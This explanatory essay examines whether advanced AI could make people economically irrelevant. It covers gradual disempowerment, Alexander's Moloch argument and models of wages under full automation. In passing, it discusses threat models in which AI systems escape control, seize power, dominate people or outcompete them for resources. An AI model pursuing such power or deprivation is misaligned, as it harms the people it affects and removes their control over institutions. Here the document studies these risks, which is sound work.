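# Superintelligence as a competitor for resources: whether advanced AI would make people economically irrelevant, and what that would do to human values

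## The argument and where it comes from

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most writing about its dangers concerns sudden events, such as a system that escapes its developers' control or a group that uses one to build a weapon, but another argument concerns a slower process. Firms, governments and makers of culture give people much of what they want, partly because they need people to work, spend, pay taxes, fight and obey. If AI did all of this more cheaply, they would no longer have that need. AI would also use land, energy and capital that people want for themselves. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think people could then lose their place in the economy and, with it, their influence over the institutions they live under.

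The argument requires only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of paid work, including physical work when it controls machines. A superintelligence would outperform people by more, which would strengthen the pressure to replace them.

### The premises

The argument applies to competitive systems, meaning sets of firms, states or other actors in which those that perform worse lose ground to those that perform better. It has three premises and a conclusion:

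1. Competitive systems give people much of what they want partly because those systems depend on people, as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who comply.
2. AI can come to fill these roles at lower cost or to a higher standard.
3. Actors who keep people in a role that AI fills better lose ground to actors who do not.
4. Therefore competition pushes people out of these roles, and one of the reasons why the systems give people what they want disappears.

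All three premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Judging whether dependence on people explains much of how markets and governments treat them requires history and political science. The claim that AI can fill the roles is a forecast about technology and its price. The claim about losing ground is partly true by definition, since a competitive system is one in which worse performers fall behind. It still takes evidence to show whether real industries and states fit that definition, and how quickly worse performers fall behind in them. A regulated monopoly, or a state without serious rivals, can keep human staff long after machines could do the work better.

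The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it may look, because the word "partly" leaves room for other reasons why institutions serve people. These include constitutions, property rights, elections, habit, affection, and perhaps AI systems that people have built to care about them. Concluding that people will actually lose out requires another empirical premise, that these other reasons are too weak to keep institutions serving people, or that they will also weaken once institutions no longer depend on people. Much of the disagreement is about this premise.

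### Alexander's four restraints

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the terms used in the recent debate, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2002, Bostrom listed a slow evolutionary process that erodes people's core values among the risks to humanity's future. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the scenario of a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has removed consciousness from it.

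Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, drew on that book to give a general account of competition. Alexander borrowed Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used him as an emblem for what the essay calls multipolar traps. In such a trap, each competitor can gain an edge by giving up something of value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. The remaining competitors end up roughly where they started, but without the thing they gave up. One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats, some of which make art. Once the island holds as many rats as it can feed, those that spend all their time looking for food leave more descendants, and after some generations no rat makes art. Another is a garment manufacturer who would like to pay his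 workers more but cannot, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Many of those rivals may also want to pay more, so the trap doesn't require anyone to be greedy.

Alexander names four restraints that have so far kept competition from stripping life down to survival. The first is spare resources, because when there are some, people can do inefficient things like making music and still survive. The second is physical limits. An owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and even a sect that wants as many children as possible has to wait nine months for each one. The third is the usefulness of satisfying people. In his example, the owners of an Ethiopian coffee plantation, however ruthless, cannot let the coffee get too bad, or Americans will stop buying it, and cannot let wages and conditions get too bad, or Ethiopians will stop working there. The fourth is coordination, in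 which people agree on rules and enforce them, mainly through governments but also through guilds, professional codes and social disapproval. Alexander regards only coordination as a good reason for hope and treats the other three as lucky circumstances.

Alexander argues that technology weakens all four. Beings that can copy themselves quickly would soon use up any spare resources. Drugs and tracking devices loosen the limits that human bodies set, and a robot that needs no food or sleep removes them. If someone invents a machine that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer has to offer its pickers anything, and without wages they also lose their value as customers. Alexander extends this to increasingly skilled workers until no one is worth employing, though he allows that a few robot owners might do well. He is less sure about coordination. The internet helps people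 organise, but technology also makes propaganda more effective, and rules work only when those who enforce them have most of the force, whereas a superintelligence would have more force than everyone else combined.

The coffee plantation example covers nearly all of the four-step argument above. However, it and the essay's other cases are illustrations. Alexander does not measure how strong any restraint is, and he treats it as obvious that robots will push people out of work or lower their pay.

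Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post in reply, calls Alexander too pessimistic and blames his apparent assumption that everyone is entirely selfish. It suggests that relaxing this to 95% selfish would go a long way towards a better outcome. But the garment manufacturer would still go bankrupt if he were kind, unless customers rewarded his kindness or the industry had enough slack for a kind firm to survive. The reply is stronger against the prospect of mass poverty, because in a very rich economy a small unselfish fraction of spending could keep everybody comfortable, though it would not by itself give them any say in what happens.

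Alexander's remedy was a single superintelligence with human values, powerful enough to end the competition. Later writers have mostly looked at what happens without one. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Kulveit and colleagues list as forerunners, considered in 2018 whether fast-multiplying AI workers could make necessities too expensive for people. In 2023 the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another, until they no longer depend on people for production or sales and so have no commercial reason to protect them.

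### The six claims of gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through step-by-step replacement by AI, without a sudden seizure of power. Human influence here means people's ability to command resources and to change what large institutions do. Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to economies, cultures and states, and build their case from six claims:

1. These large systems currently satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
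2. Two things keep them that way: explicit human actions, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' implicit reliance on human work and thought.
3. If that reliance shrinks, people's explicit and implicit influence both shrink, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
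5. The systems affect one another, so that trouble in one can worsen trouble in the rest.
6. If they go wrong together, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues use a system's "alignment" to mean only that it gives people what they want. They do not claim that existing markets or governments are just, or assume that machines will be hostile. Every step in the process they describe can be a sensible decision by a manager or an official, so they think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. They published a shorter version with the same central thesis, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2025.

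The argument depends mainly on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution, such as voting, striking, boycotting a company, or buying from one whose conduct they approve of. People exert implicit control without trying to, because a firm has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a government that orders its police to do something outrageous has to find police who will do it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, but that its importance is hard to see because nobody has experienced its absence. That is a fair observation, but it also makes the claim difficult to test. The nearest comparisons are states that get most of their income from oil and little from taxing their citizens.

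Explicit control depends on implicit control less clearly than the third claim implies. Strikes do depend on it, because employers lose nothing when people whose work nobody needs stop working. A boycott works only if the boycotters have money to withhold. Voting is different, because the law gives a pensioner's vote the same weight as a surgeon's. The third claim holds for elections only if governments respect the results partly because they need the voters for something else. That may be true, but it is a claim about politics and can't be settled by forecasting AI.

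According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up around 70% of American gross domestic product, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for human work, has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most consumers have money to spend chiefly because they can do useful work. If AI took over the work and nobody redistributed the proceeds, household spending would fall along with wages, and firms would have less reason to make what households want.

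The figures show that the present economy runs largely on human work and purchases, but not that this is why people are treated as well as they are. If the labour share barely moved over a century in which Americans' legal rights and working conditions changed a great deal, the share cannot explain those changes. At most, it is a background condition that made them possible.

Kulveit and colleagues support the premise that firms that resist adopting AI lose ground by listing several pressures. Companies that insist on close human oversight would decide more slowly than rivals that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing capacity needed to run it. Employers must pay social contributions and at least the minimum wage for human staff, with few equivalent costs for AI. Employers and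 students also have little reason to invest in training for a job that looks likely to be automated, which makes the AI more necessary when it arrives.

The fifth claim answers the objection that one institution can correct another. States regulate markets, so perhaps a government could tax AI profits to support everybody. This would solve the problem of income but create a political one, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Institutions can also influence each other in harmful ways, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

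### Low wages, a small share and lost influence

Discussions of this subject often confuse outcomes that can occur separately, such as low wages and a small labour share. A wage is an absolute amount, and in the worst case it is too low to pay for what a person needs to stay alive. The labour share is the proportion of output paid for human work. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them for human work. If output then grows tenfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 12%, the same workers receive 120 units, twice what they had before.

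Influence can change independently of both. A retired person earns no wage, yet votes and may own part of many companies through a pension fund. A well-paid engineer in a dictatorship may have almost no say in how the country is run. Economic irrelevance means that output would barely fall if people stopped working. People could be irrelevant in this sense and still be rich and powerful, if their wealth and power didn't depend on their work.

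Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep or even increase their purchasing power, while AI systems command a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. Rapid growth might hide the change until most economic activity served purposes that meant nothing to any human. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy by the usual measures. Evidence for the relative case is therefore not evidence for the absolute one, and someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept relative disempowerment with few regrets. Kulveit and colleagues would count even that as an enormous loss of human potential.

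The philosophical paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes power over people from the power to do things. Domination is illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach's power over the team isn't domination, because the players consent to it and it is used for their benefit. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build good lives for themselves, by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the broad course of civilisation.

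These can occur separately. Bales imagines people who keep control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Such people would not be incapacitated, and perhaps nobody would dominate them, but they would have no part in most of what happened. Bales concedes that some readers will not want to call this disempowerment. His paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, so applying his terms to the gradual case takes some care. Disenfranchisement fits that case well, but domination fits less easily, because a market can leave people without influence even though no one in particular rules them.

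People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, people whose food supply fails because of careless automation have lost control. But handing decisions to machines need not disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They call disempowerment permanent only when no realistic way back remains.

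### Replacement and rivalry

AI can harm people's economic position by taking over the work they are paid for or by competing with them for resources such as electricity, land and raw materials. Either can happen without the other. Machines could do all human work while consuming very little, which would make goods cheap but leave open who receives the income. Data centres could outbid households for electricity without replacing a single worker. The combination is worse than either alone, because people's income falls while the things they need become more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy of this kind, in which entertainment is abundant but basic necessities are hard to afford.

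Bales notes that an AI system has a reason to dominate people only within a range of ability he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not dominate them, and a much stronger one would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their resistance. So if people became useless to AI, it would lose one motive for coercing them, but also a motive for keeping them unharmed. An AI that competes with people for resources could deprive them without wanting anything from them.

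How far such a system would go depends on its goals. Many philosophers and AI researchers accept some version of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Bales thinks severe deprivation becomes likely only if some systems have long-term, large-scale goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. He finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative. Commercial competition could deprive people even if no system had such goals. A company that buys up power for its data centres may only be providing what its customers pay for, but the households it outbids would still be short of electricity.

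## What AI that can do all work would do to wages

A household that competes with data centres for electricity can still pay its bills if its members earn enough, so a lot depends on what employers would pay people once AI could do any job. Economists usually start from the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker or one more hour. In a competitive market, the marginal product sets the wage. If another baker adds $25 of bread an hour, no bakery will pay her $30, and a bakery that pays her $15 can expect a rival to offer more. Real employers can often pay less than the marginal product, but wages still rise and fall with it as long as employers pay a fairly steady fraction of it.

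Machines have mostly raised the marginal product of labour. They took over some tasks and made people more productive at the rest, and average wages rose over two centuries. But that automation was only partial. The economist Phil Trammell, of the research organisation Epoch AI, pointed out in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people still do some of the work behind every product, counting the whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, about half of the value goes to labour if you include the work behind the parts and the machines. AGI could do that work too, along with any new jobs it created.

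In an online essay, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell notes that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly reduces the labour share. Total wages could therefore rise or fall.

### More workers on the same land

A simple model with a bleak result comes from Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article that Epoch AI published. Barnett treats each AGI as an additional worker. Output is

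Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs would double output. Land is a fixed factor, meaning an input whose supply investment cannot increase. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c

The exponent on L is negative because a is below 1, so extra workers, human or artificial, lower the wage unless capital or technology also grows.

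Barnett gives no values for the exponents, so this example assumes that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AGI multiplies the amount of labour by 1,000.

| What changes | Output | Wage, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Labour × 1,000 | × 63 | 6% |
| Labour and capital × 1,000 | × 501 | 50% |
| Labour and capital × 1,000, technology × 2 | × 1,002 | 100% |

In all three cases people supply a thousandth of the labour, so their share of income falls from 60% to 0.06%. Depending on the case, their wage ranges from a small fraction of its old level to the same as before.

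The first row describes what could happen soon after AGI. The world's computing capacity for running AI systems doubles every few years, whereas Barnett expects that doubling the American railway network would take a monumental effort, so AI workers might multiply much faster than the equipment they need. He also accepts that AI could speed up construction and research, which would move the economy towards the lower rows. He thinks wages could well stay level or rise for many years.

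Barnett's long-run pessimism rests on the claim that technology cannot improve forever. If A, the level of technology, grew just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding workers lowers wages because land and some other factors of production are fixed. Similarly, before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept most people near a subsistence wage, which is just enough to keep a person alive. Starvation stopped wages from falling further by reducing the number of workers. An AGI doesn't eat, so the wage floor in Barnett's model is the cost of the energy that runs it, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

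Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These are personal guesses, not results from the model. The argument about the limits of technology gives little support to the 20-year figure, because he believes those limits are still far away. That figure has to rest mainly on AI workers multiplying faster than factories and roads. The guesses cover only wages, and people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Barnett describes himself as broadly optimistic about how well they will live.

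People can easily underestimate how far wages would have to fall to reach subsistence. For someone who earns thirty times what survival costs, the exponents above imply that labour would have to grow about 5,000-fold, with nothing else growing, before her wage fell that far. If capital grew in proportion to labour, both would have to grow about 600-trillion-fold.

Those figures assume that the cost of survival moves in line with other prices, but food and housing require land. In this model, the amount of land an hour's pay can rent depends only on the amount of land per worker, so a thousandfold increase in labour cuts it by a factor of 1,000, whatever happens to capital or technology. If a person needed nothing but land to survive, a thirtyfold increase in labour would be enough to bring the worker in the example down to subsistence. The danger therefore depends heavily on how far technology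 can reduce the land needed to feed and house someone.

### Wages and the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a much more optimistic result about wages. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of work if it has enough compute, and that compute grows without limit. For each kind of work, a machine needs a certain amount of compute to do what one person does. For physical work, "compute" also covers other inputs, such as energy.

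Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. If the amount of it stayed fixed while the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food, research and national defence. Supplementary work, perhaps including hospitality, design and literature, can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. As compute becomes abundant, machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because otherwise its price would rise until automating it became profitable. People may still do some bottleneck work alongside machines, and may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work.

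At that point a worker is worth the compute she saves. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes

Y = A·(Q + H)

where Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is now the output that one more unit of compute produces. Each person earns A multiplied by the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work she can do. People in supplementary jobs earn less than their replacement would cost, since a firm would otherwise automate the job.

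Trammell argues that wages need not fall to almost nothing even if a machine could do the same job with electricity that now costs a few cents, because the electricity would become more valuable. If a kilowatt-hour can produce as much as a skilled worker, its owner can charge accordingly, and hiring the person saves that kilowatt-hour for another use. Electricity would stay cheap only if extra work had become worth little throughout the economy, and that requires some further reason, such as a shortage of land.

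A rough calculation, not Restrepo's own, shows how loose the cap on wages is at present. He cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, although in one passage he gives 10^16 as the lower end. If 10^15 operations a second rented for $2 an hour, a price chosen only for illustration, the cap would lie between $2 and $2,000 an hour. At the upper end, that rental price would have to fall to three cents an hour before the computer became cheaper than a worker on $30 an hour. The estimates also concern brains, and software might need much less or much more computation to do the same job.

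The price of compute also doesn't have to fall steadily. Patel observed in June 2026 that the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better. He attributed this to more capable AI models, which made each hour of computing more valuable. A higher price for compute raises the cap on wages, so people whose skills machines can copy may benefit when demand for other uses of the machines pushes that price up.

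The labour share still tends towards zero in Restrepo's model, because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. The fall could take a while. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10^21 operations a second, the equivalent of between a thousand and a million human brains. Computing capacity would have to grow between a million-fold and a billion-fold from that level (20 to 30 doublings) before 8 billion people made up less than 1% of the combined capacity of brains and computers. He also cites a theoretical maximum of 10^54 operations a second, which is far more than this would take.

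Even so, total wages in the model never fall below their pre-AGI level. Restrepo proves this by imagining a zone without AGI. Suppose a small but representative group of workers produced 1,000 units of output before AGI and received all of it as wages. After AGI arrives, they could move to the zone and work exactly as before. Production has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so a small copy of the old economy is as productive per person as the original, and the group would again produce 1,000 units. The economy outside would lose their marginal product, which equals their wages after AGI. If those wages were only 900, the move would raise total output by 100. But firms in a competitive economy have already arranged production so that no such move can raise output, so the group must be earning at least 1,000.

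The proof covers workers as a group, and individuals can do worse. If compute is the main constraint, automation spreads gradually and wages change smoothly. If software is the main constraint, so that firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how, wages can drop suddenly. People with a given skill may earn a large premium while their last task can't yet be automated, then lose that premium as soon as a program can do it.

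Restrepo's title refers to people's economic irrelevance, which in his model arrives with higher average wages than they earn today.

### Land and machines in the no-AGI zone

The people who set up the zone would need land for it. If they also needed farmland or energy, they would have to outbid the AGI economy, and their old way of working might no longer be worth the cost. Restrepo acknowledges that his reasoning about wages holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Barnett assumes in his long-run case that some essential inputs cannot expand. Most of their disagreement comes from this difference, which can't be settled with either model because it depends on what people will need and what engineers will manage to do.

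Restrepo adds that wages and rents combined would still rise even if land were scarce, which is some reassurance for workers who own land but not for those who rent.

Ordinary equipment can cause the same trouble as land. Restrepo's economy starts with no compute or other machines, so workers receive everything they produce. Actual workers use tools and buildings that mostly belong to other people, who may find a better use for their money. Trammell models an economy in which capital can become either more robots or equipment that helps human and robot workers equally. Suppose that a third of income goes to equipment and that each worker has $100,000 of it. By Trammell's formula, wages then end up higher than before if a robot that matches one person costs more than $200,000, and lower if it costs less. Above that price, investors first buy more equipment, which raises pay until robots become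 an equally good investment. Below it, they move money out of equipment and into robots, which leaves less equipment for each worker.

In another of his examples, machines produce alone in one sector and need people in the other. If only the machines that work alone improve, their owners move capital into that sector, workers keep only the most necessary tools, and wages fall towards zero, even though nothing in the example is in fixed supply. If the technology that helps workers improves just as fast, wages rise instead. Wages could therefore depend heavily on which kind of machine engineers improve.

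Leaving aside such differences between kinds of capital, Trammell says the effect of full automation on wages depends on whether AI replaces people perfectly or still makes them slightly more productive, and on what happens to output when labour and capital both double.

| If labour and capital both double | AI still complements people a little | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Output less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
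| Output exactly doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| Output more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Barnett's long-run economy belongs in the top right of the table, because fixed land keeps output from doubling. Trammell thinks exact doubling is a reasonable approximation near present conditions, since owners of natural resources currently receive only a small share of output. This small share is good evidence about moderate growth but much weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase, because the share paid for land could rise steeply if nothing else can replace land.

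A commenter on the essay, evidently Barnett, wrote that these were almost exactly the conditions in his article, and that he found them fairly plausible. Another commenter, apparently Trammell, suggested that he himself might be the more pessimistic of the two, because capital could also move away from workers in the way just described.

The table also helps answer a common objection to Barnett, that he counts AI as labour although it is a machine, and more machines have historically meant higher wages. Trammell's examples treat AI as capital throughout, and wages still fall in some of them. Earlier machines raised wages because people had to operate them or do the tasks they couldn't, but an AI that can do every job would not need people for either. Others reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, but Barnett points out that this guarantees gains from trade,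 not wages that buy enough food.

### Rising wages before a collapse

A different reply is that AI will not take over all work at once. People would move into the remaining jobs, many of them supervising AI, and their pay might keep rising for a long time. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this stage and find that pay can rise and then collapse, even while there are still jobs only people can do.

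One economic model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Over time, machines become able to do increasingly demanding tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a firm cannot make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. When machines take over a task, output rises because there is plenty of capital to do it with, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. But the people who used to do that task now compete for the work that is left. At first, the increase in value outweighs the added competition. When only a few human tasks remain, so many people crowd into them that human work is no longer scarce.

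In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour and the tasks complement one another strongly. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then start to fall at around 83% and lose about 85% of their value. By 91%, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, even though only people can do the remaining 9% of tasks. Wages are highest shortly before they fall, so pay alone would be a misleading guide to workers' prospects.

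More capital postpones this point, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, output and wages both grow, with output rising at about 2% a year.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
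- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

Wages do worse if production also depends on something in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add such a factor and give it 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario, and human labor stops being scarce after about 25. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster progress can raise wages again after a collapse. They think both effects are likely to matter but don't combine them in one model.

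How far wages would fall is less certain than these figures suggest. Trammell calls their calculation of the final wage "misguided". They adjust a formula to fit the present economy, then make machines perfect substitutes for people while holding one other number in the formula constant. Holding a different number constant could give almost any final wage, and Trammell says he confirmed with Korinek that there was no particular reason for the choice. Whether wages end up above or below their present level depends on that choice, but workers are crowded into fewer tasks either way.

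Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the complexity of the tasks they can do. A shrinking group at the top may earn more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to what it would cost to have machines do their work. Average pay could therefore stay high for some time after most workers' pay had started to fall.

### Work that people want other people to do

Some work may remain human because customers or voters want it to. Korinek and Suh call such jobs nostalgic and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, human work stays scarce and wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh also calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their 20-year scenario, the limits on automation begin to matter in year 14. Wages then keep growing instead of collapsing.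 Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

They also give two reasons why such jobs might not last. If AI judges proved clearly fairer and more consistent than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to humans. And a robot might eventually do a priest's work so convincingly that nobody could tell it from a human priest.

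Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour and as skilled as the best in the world, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He allows that such a system might be too expensive to be practical, but it would still limit what human therapists could charge.

This reasoning holds when customers want a result, such as relief from anxiety, but not when they want a person to have done the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, described an experiment on this preference in the interview with Patel. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay, in real money, for an art print. They told some that a person had made it and others that AI had. When only one copy existed, people valued the human print much more than the AI print. When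 there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print's value didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist.

More computing power cannot turn an AI-made print into a human-made one, so Restrepo's cap would not apply to this kind of work. But the experiment suggests that the market for it might be small. Much of the premium disappeared when the artist's work reached more buyers, so she could not earn much more by selling copies. And customers probably care more about who did the work in art than in any other field.

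Imas bases his case on jobs like a doctor's rather than on artists and performers. AI might do nearly everything in such a job while patients still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and offer support. No one knows whether they would pay enough to keep many people in work. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data, and that someone would have to ask customers, for each role, what they would pay for the same service with and without a person.

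In the same interview, Trammell predicted that people will spend only a negligible share of their money on such services, though he said it could go either way. He compared today's economists with a Mongolian of the distant past trying to foresee the effects of automation. That person might have expected people to get all the yogurt, yurts and horse transport they could want, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a very small share of spending. If AI keeps producing new goods that people want, most of the money will go to those. If people tire of machine-made goods faster than production grows, human services could receive most of it.

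Even trillions of robots could account for less spending than a few billion people do. Patel noted that the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillion-fold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling.

A small share of spending could also support high wages. If output grew a thousandfold and people spent 1% of it on human services, the people providing them would receive ten times today's entire output, or about 17 times what all workers earn now. Whether they could live well on that would depend on the price of land and other resources that both people and machines use.

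People who earn their living by serving one another would also need customers with money. Patel pointed out that they will buy machine-made goods too, so money leaves their part of the economy. Since machines don't buy services from people such as baristas, the money returns only if the machines' owners spend it on human services, or if a government taxes those owners and gives the money to others.

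## What wages, jobs and spending show so far

If AI had already begun to make people economically irrelevant, the labour share would be falling as more output went to machines and their owners. Pay would be falling, or at least lagging, in jobs where AI substitutes for people. Household spending would weaken later, once lost wages outweighed what people received from dividends, benefits or loans.

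These signs may not appear early. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can be highest shortly before they collapse, so high wages today are weak evidence that workers are safe. National totals also change slowly, while a firm that needs fewer beginners can stop hiring them at once. Data on who gets hired are therefore the most useful early evidence.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

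The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, overall employment rose by about 6%, and even in the group most exposed to AI it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment grew by about 10% in the three least exposed groups but fell by about 11% in the two most exposed, leaving it 19% lower there than if it had kept pace. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

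This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to do. Some users hand over a whole task, while others ask for help with it. Jobs for the youngest workers declined in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, and the link was weaker for older workers. There was no such decline in occupations where users mostly wanted help. This fits the claim that employers cut back on people where AI can replace them, but the researchers describe their results as patterns, not proof of cause.

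After inflation, base salaries moved in much the same way in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed with one employer, salaries grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Employers may also find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less for it, so weaker demand could affect hiring before pay.

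Even if AI caused the entire gap, the labour share would barely change. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022, so the missing jobs are roughly 1% of all jobs. With a labour share of around 60%, losing all of that pay would lower the share by less than 0.7 percentage points. The actual effect would be smaller still, because young workers earn less than average. An ordinary business cycle can move the labour share by that much.

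### Remote work, interest rates and education

Remote work is a rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that beginners are harder to supervise and train when everyone works from home, so firms prefer experienced people. The occupations that shifted to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

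Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large difference in either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that actually advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than similar firms and regions.

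Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share. In their main estimate, accounting for remote work narrows the gap between the most and least exposed occupations only from about 18 to 15 percentage points. The two teams use different records and define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. Neither result rules out the other explanation, and Lambert and Schindler say theirs is compatible with strong effects of AI on the labour market.

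Other researchers also suspect remote work. According to Temple University (2026), a working paper by its economist Joshua Mask found no consistent negative effects on new workers' pay, hours or employment in AI-exposed occupations. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

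The payroll data partly support Deming on timing. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then began to fall back after mid-2020 and has since lost about 30 percentage points. The first 13 points reversed the boom, returning relative employment to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. A return to normal would not explain the other 17 points, which came later.

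Iscenko and Millet (2026) attribute the gap to the steep rise in interest rates that began in 2022. But the gap kept widening after rates levelled off and started to fall, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes it. That adjustment may miss the effect on office work, because the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods.

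Education makes a bigger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It could also mean that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

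The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. In the American Community Survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed by about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparable figure in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, is about 13 points. The 19% figure therefore probably overstates the national gap.

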